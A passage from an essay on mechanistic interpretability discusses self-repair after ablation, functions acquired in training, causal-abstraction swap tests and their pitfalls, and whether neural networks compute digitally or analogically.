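where λ is the strength of the earlier part's signal. A λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it. "Own" is what the later part contributes without that signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the part contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 after an ablation. It looks like a backup that has switched on, although its response to the signal never changed.

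Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two units accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal from those units and measured 81 later directions. Of these, 68 responded linearly, with a clear slope, 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the responses at two others fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91).

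In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the formula, and all seven opposed the signal. This agrees with earlier work. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that push down the predicted name account for 39% of the self-repair. Those heads have less to push down when the name movers are removed.

If this account is right, ablation still measures a real effect, but it is the net effect of a part and the parts that counteract it. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to Mary's lead and a later head responds by subtracting 3. Removing the name mover then lowers the lead by only 1. Path patching can separate the two effects because it changes what the name mover sends to the output while the later head still receives the normal signal.

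The straight lines are also some evidence that these parts do not exchange digits. If the signal worked as a digit, small changes in its strength would have no effect, but these parts responded in proportion. The evidence is limited because the lines are averages over many statements. If each statement had its own threshold, abrupt responses at different strengths could average out to something close to a line.

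### Functions acquired in training

On the mechanistic account, a component must have a function, not just an effect on the output. Nobody designed the name movers to perform a function, the way engineers design logic gates. Rabiza holds that a network's parts acquire specialized functions during training, often ones the designers did not anticipate.

Biologists face a similar problem, since nobody designed the heart either. A common answer, the etiological account, is that an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. This account extends fairly naturally to networks. Training strengthens a weight when doing so reduces the error, so an attention head that copies names has its present form because copying reduced the error.

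The parallel between training and natural selection is imperfect, because natural selection works on a population of organisms that reproduce, whereas training adjusts a single network in small steps. But the etiological account requires only that a part exists in its present form because of what it does, and training can produce such parts. A network also contains remnants of its random starting weights and side effects of useful changes, so not every effect that an ablation reveals is a function.

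This account supports a broad description of the name movers. Engineers trained GPT-2 to predict text in general, so training presumably rewarded copying wherever it helped, including copying names.

The heads that make the right name less likely are a harder case. Wang and colleagues suggest they may hedge the model's predictions, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If so, training gave them a function, even though they make the model less useful to someone who only wants the right name. Piccinini's later account defines functions by the goals of organisms, so applying it would require deciding whose goals count, the user's or those of the engineers who wanted accurate probabilities.

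Self-repair itself is probably not a function. McGrath and colleagues found it in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having spares. No part of those models went missing during training, so training could not have rewarded any part for replacing another. In Ahmad and colleagues' account, the opposing parts perform their function in the intact network, and repair could arise as a side effect, just as a heart makes noise as a side effect of pumping blood.

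## What interpretability gains or loses under each answer

Causal abstraction is a family of methods for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers match the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, copy a state from a run on one input into a run on another, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The small XOR network passed a test of this kind for two rival algorithms. How much such a test can establish depends partly on whether the network's states are digital, analog or neither.

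### Swapping states between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first and stores the result at some location L. To test this, researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. They then repeat the first run, but replace the state at L with the one from the second run. If L holds x + y, the network adds 9, the sum of 4 and 5, to the 3 from the first input and returns 12 instead of 6.

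That result alone is weak evidence because each number in the second input is three larger than its counterpart in the first, so the output would be 12 whichever pair the network had added. A swap from the input 4, 6, 9 would give a different output for each pair.

| What L holds | Output after a swap from 4, 5, 6 | Output after a swap from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
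| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

A complete test covers every pair of inputs, which for numbers from 0 to 9 means a million swaps. For larger tasks, researchers sample pairs and report how often the output matches the prediction. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. Geiger and colleagues used the method on networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. A model based on the transformer BERT was right about 88% of the time and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase, but a recurrent network that was right 46% of the time did not match it.

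Some swaps help test whether a state is a digit. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 7 both give x + y = 3, so swapping their states at L should leave the first output at 6. If the output stays the same for all such pairs, the network treats every state that stands for 3 the same. But a swap only uses states that the network reaches on real inputs, so researchers also have to nudge the state to show that the network removes small disturbances.

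Networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. Suppose one unit holds s + z and another holds s − z, where s is x + y. The units hold 6 and 0 when x, y and z are 1, 2 and 3, and 19 and 1 when they are 4, 6 and 9. Swapping either unit between the two inputs would change both s and z. Researchers can recover s as half the sum of the two activations and z as half their difference. To swap only s into the first input, they change it from 3 to 10, keep z at 3, and convert back, which sets the units to 13 and 7. The output is then 13, as the hypothesis predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such combinations of activations automatically by rotating a layer's activation space until the swaps give the predicted outputs.

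In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues argue that implementation consists in a match of this kind. A system implements an algorithm if one can translate the system's variables reversibly into new ones and group these so that every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the system with the same effect. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. It identifies what makes a difference to the outcome and says what would happen if things were different.
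2. An algorithm is itself a causal model, since it consists of variables and rules that set their values, and one can override a rule to see what follows.
3. A match answers every such question about the algorithm's variables, and lets someone change one variable while leaving the others alone.
4. A match therefore provides everything that a causal explanation of this kind requires.

The main example is a network that judges whether two pairs of items show the same relation. The pairs count as alike if the items match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers compared the network with an algorithm that decides whether the items in each pair match and then compares the two results. They found no match between the algorithm and the network's individual units, but they did find one after rotating the activation space of a layer.

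Geiger and colleagues note that Piccinini denies the first premise. On the mechanistic account, a system must also have parts whose function is to compute, and a match does not establish that it has them. A match also does not make a network digital, because an algorithm's variables can take two values or any real number. The researcher determines which kind of state to look for by choosing the algorithm.

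### When the matching can be anything

The definition doesn't specify which translations researchers may use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers who may use any reversible translation can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. The proof assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

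Roughly, if a layer preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input and calculate any variable from it. After a swap, the translation can select a hidden state that happens to lead to the predicted output. The researcher then attributes the translation's computation to the network. This is a stronger form of Putnam's argument about the rock, because the match holds under interventions and not just in the record of one run.

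Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem arises in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order of the names. When the translation was itself a neural network, swap accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear translations, only a fully trained model came close to a perfect match, and its swap accuracy followed its performance during training.

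On the task with two pairs, however, an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item stayed near chance (50%) under every learned translation tested, probably because the translations were too small. A translation trained on sentences with one set of names also failed on sentences with other names.

These results suggest three remedies. If researchers have reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, they can allow only linear translations. They can report how swap accuracy rises with the complexity of the translation, although nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. And they can test the match on inputs unlike those they used to find it.

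Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that a translation can mislead even if it is linear. Suppose one direction in a language model represents the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on the verb, while another makes the verb plural if its value is above zero. The values along these directions are (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". A researcher copies the sum of the two values from "the woman" to "the man" and leaves their difference alone. This changes the values for "the man" to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb only because the translation has connected two unrelated directions.

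The researchers found a more troubling case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry a 1 into the tens column, as digital column addition would require. If the model has such a variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find the variable using rotation alone, but they could using a slightly more flexible linear translation. Yet removing the two dimensions they found lowered the model's accuracy only to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but more likely the model barely uses those dimensions to add.

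Geometry offers a further check on whether the model uses a variable. When it does, as with whether a subject is singular or plural, ordinary states already lie in the region that produces the corresponding output. In the carry case, ordinary states all lay where the output did not change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer.

### If the network is digital

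A finite program can describe a digital network exactly. Automata extraction, which recovered the two states of the parity network, is the method that depends most on the network being digital. Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between today's searches for circuits in language models and early extraction work from the 1990s.

The gain is greatest for untested inputs. To prove that the parity network is right on strings of every length, a researcher would only need to show that it starts in an even state, that each type of state gives the right output, and that all four transitions hold. Correctness then follows one symbol at a time. But the transitions must hold for every reachable hidden vector of each type, not just the recorded ones.

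If the types are only approximate, the extracted program still looks exact, so the mistake is easy to miss. Suppose each transition in an extracted automaton is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent. The automaton has a 99% chance of matching the network over ten symbols, but only a 37% chance over 1,000.

### If the network is analog

If a network is analog, researchers need to describe it geometrically or dynamically, by specifying the curve or surface its states lie on and how the network moves them. They fit this shape to the hidden states, move a state along it, and check whether the output changes by the predicted amount. A few formulas can then describe values between those tested, as the rotations in the clock network do.

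Claims about such a network need error bounds, because a small error in a quantity can change the prediction. Suppose an explanation of how a model breaks lines of text gives the current character count to within five. We can use it to predict a line break if the next word would overrun the margin by eight characters, but not if the word would overrun it by two.

If the network is digital, a smooth curve through two clusters of states is misleading. It implies that a point between the clusters has an intermediate effect, but a digital network would treat that point as belonging to one cluster or the other. A researcher who moved a state a short way along the curve would see no change in the output and might wrongly conclude that the state did not matter.

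Researchers can also choose the wrong geometry. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that represent each symbol by a direction and its position by the size of the value along that direction. Suppose a symbol adds 1 along its direction when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. The sequence AA then gives 1.1 along A's direction, while AB gives 1 along A's direction and 0.1 along B's. No direction holds only the second symbol, so a linear swap cannot exchange that symbol cleanly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear translation, although some features need more than one dimension.

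### Proved bounds on performance

Some researchers have turned explanations of networks with continuous activations into proofs about the networks' performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each transformer's single attention head gave an integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, and copied the one with the most weight.

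The longest proof runs a model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one splits the model into its separate routes from input to output. Gross and colleagues proved that a model gives the right answer for a list if it does so for certain simpler lists, which contain only the original list's largest number, its last number and at most one other number from it. The shortest proofs also rely on the explanation of how attention favours larger numbers.

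| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case for the unexplained parts. Suppose ten parts of a network each shift a score by 0.1 in an unknown direction, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. A proof without information about the directions has to allow for a total of 1, which could change the answer, so it can't guarantee that the network gives the right one.

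Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the product of matrices that determines attention. They could approximate the finished product with little error by keeping only its main direction. But when they kept only the main direction of each matrix and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be tighter when the main direction accounted for more of the product, so the tightness of a bound also measures how faithful an explanation is.

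Chains of logic gates avoid this accumulation because each gate restores its output to a standard value, so engineers can check gates one at a time. A trained network that restored its states to standard values would have the same advantage. Without restoration, whoever writes the proof has to show in some other way that the leftover errors do not build up.

Another approach, used in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), is to start with a network whose weights carry out a known algorithm and limit how far training can move them. Most of the original interpretation then still applies, and a theorem bounds how much worse the network can do on new data than on its training data. This bound holds with a chosen probability, whereas the proofs about the largest number hold with certainty for a particular set of weights.

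### If the answer varies

A network may not be in one clear computational state. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, and ran swap tests on every layer. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, and only the total by layer 11. In between, no partial sum passed the tests consistently, though x + y did best, probably because GPT-2 has no access to z when it processes y. The model seemed to move gradually from separate numbers to a total instead of completing one addition and then the other.

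Pîslar and colleagues responded by combining algorithms. Their method assigns each input to the algorithm that best describes how the network handles it, or to none if no algorithm is accurate enough, so a stricter standard leaves more inputs unexplained. The method also assumes that the network uses different algorithms for different inputs. If it does not, the assignments may reflect coincidences, such as the swap from 4, 5, 6 that gave 12 whichever pair the network had added. Checking the assignments on new swaps would help to expose such coincidences.

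Researchers can't reliably infer a network's method from its task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, although small transformers do clock arithmetic by rotation. A researcher who looked only for rotations in Llama would have missed the base-10 addition.

Networks that are neither digital nor analog would need their own methods. For example, if a spiking network computes with the timing of its spikes, copying average firing rates from one run to another would lose that timing. Working case by case avoids such mistakes, but explaining how a network does one task then gives little basis for predicting how it will do another. And if a single program did underlie several tasks, separate explanations could miss it.

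### Whether the label matters

On a deflationary view, interpretability needs explanations that predict and control behaviour, and a researcher who has one gains nothing by also calling the network digital or analog. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends a similar position. It argues that a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and it rejects the idea that each network has one true decomposition. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. The survey by Barez and colleagues also describes a pragmatic strand of interpretability, aimed at useful safety interventions, alongside an ambitious one that seeks complete understanding.

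Geiger and colleagues reply that even someone who cares only about prediction has to care which match reflects how the network works. They grant that for one fixed set of inputs, any successful match gives all the control anyone could want. But researchers nearly always want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and an arbitrary match doesn't help with that. They cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

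Whether a network's states are digital or continuous affects predictions of this kind. In the parity network, for example, it determines whether behavior on short strings is a guide to behavior on long ones.

The same issue arises when researchers try to control a model. Researchers could use the two dimensions in Llama to change the tens digit as if they had changed a carry, but deleting those dimensions would have done almost nothing to stop the model from carrying.

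*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network's learned structure contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour. By its standard, even an explanation whose outputs are always right is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is demanding, given that researchers found many rival explanations for one tiny XOR network.

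A deflationist can accept the points about prediction and control without accepting an ideal explanation or using the words "digital" and "analog". Researchers would then ask directly whether a network's states fall into finitely many types and whether the network removes small errors. The answers determine how far they can trust an explanation beyond the inputs they have tested.
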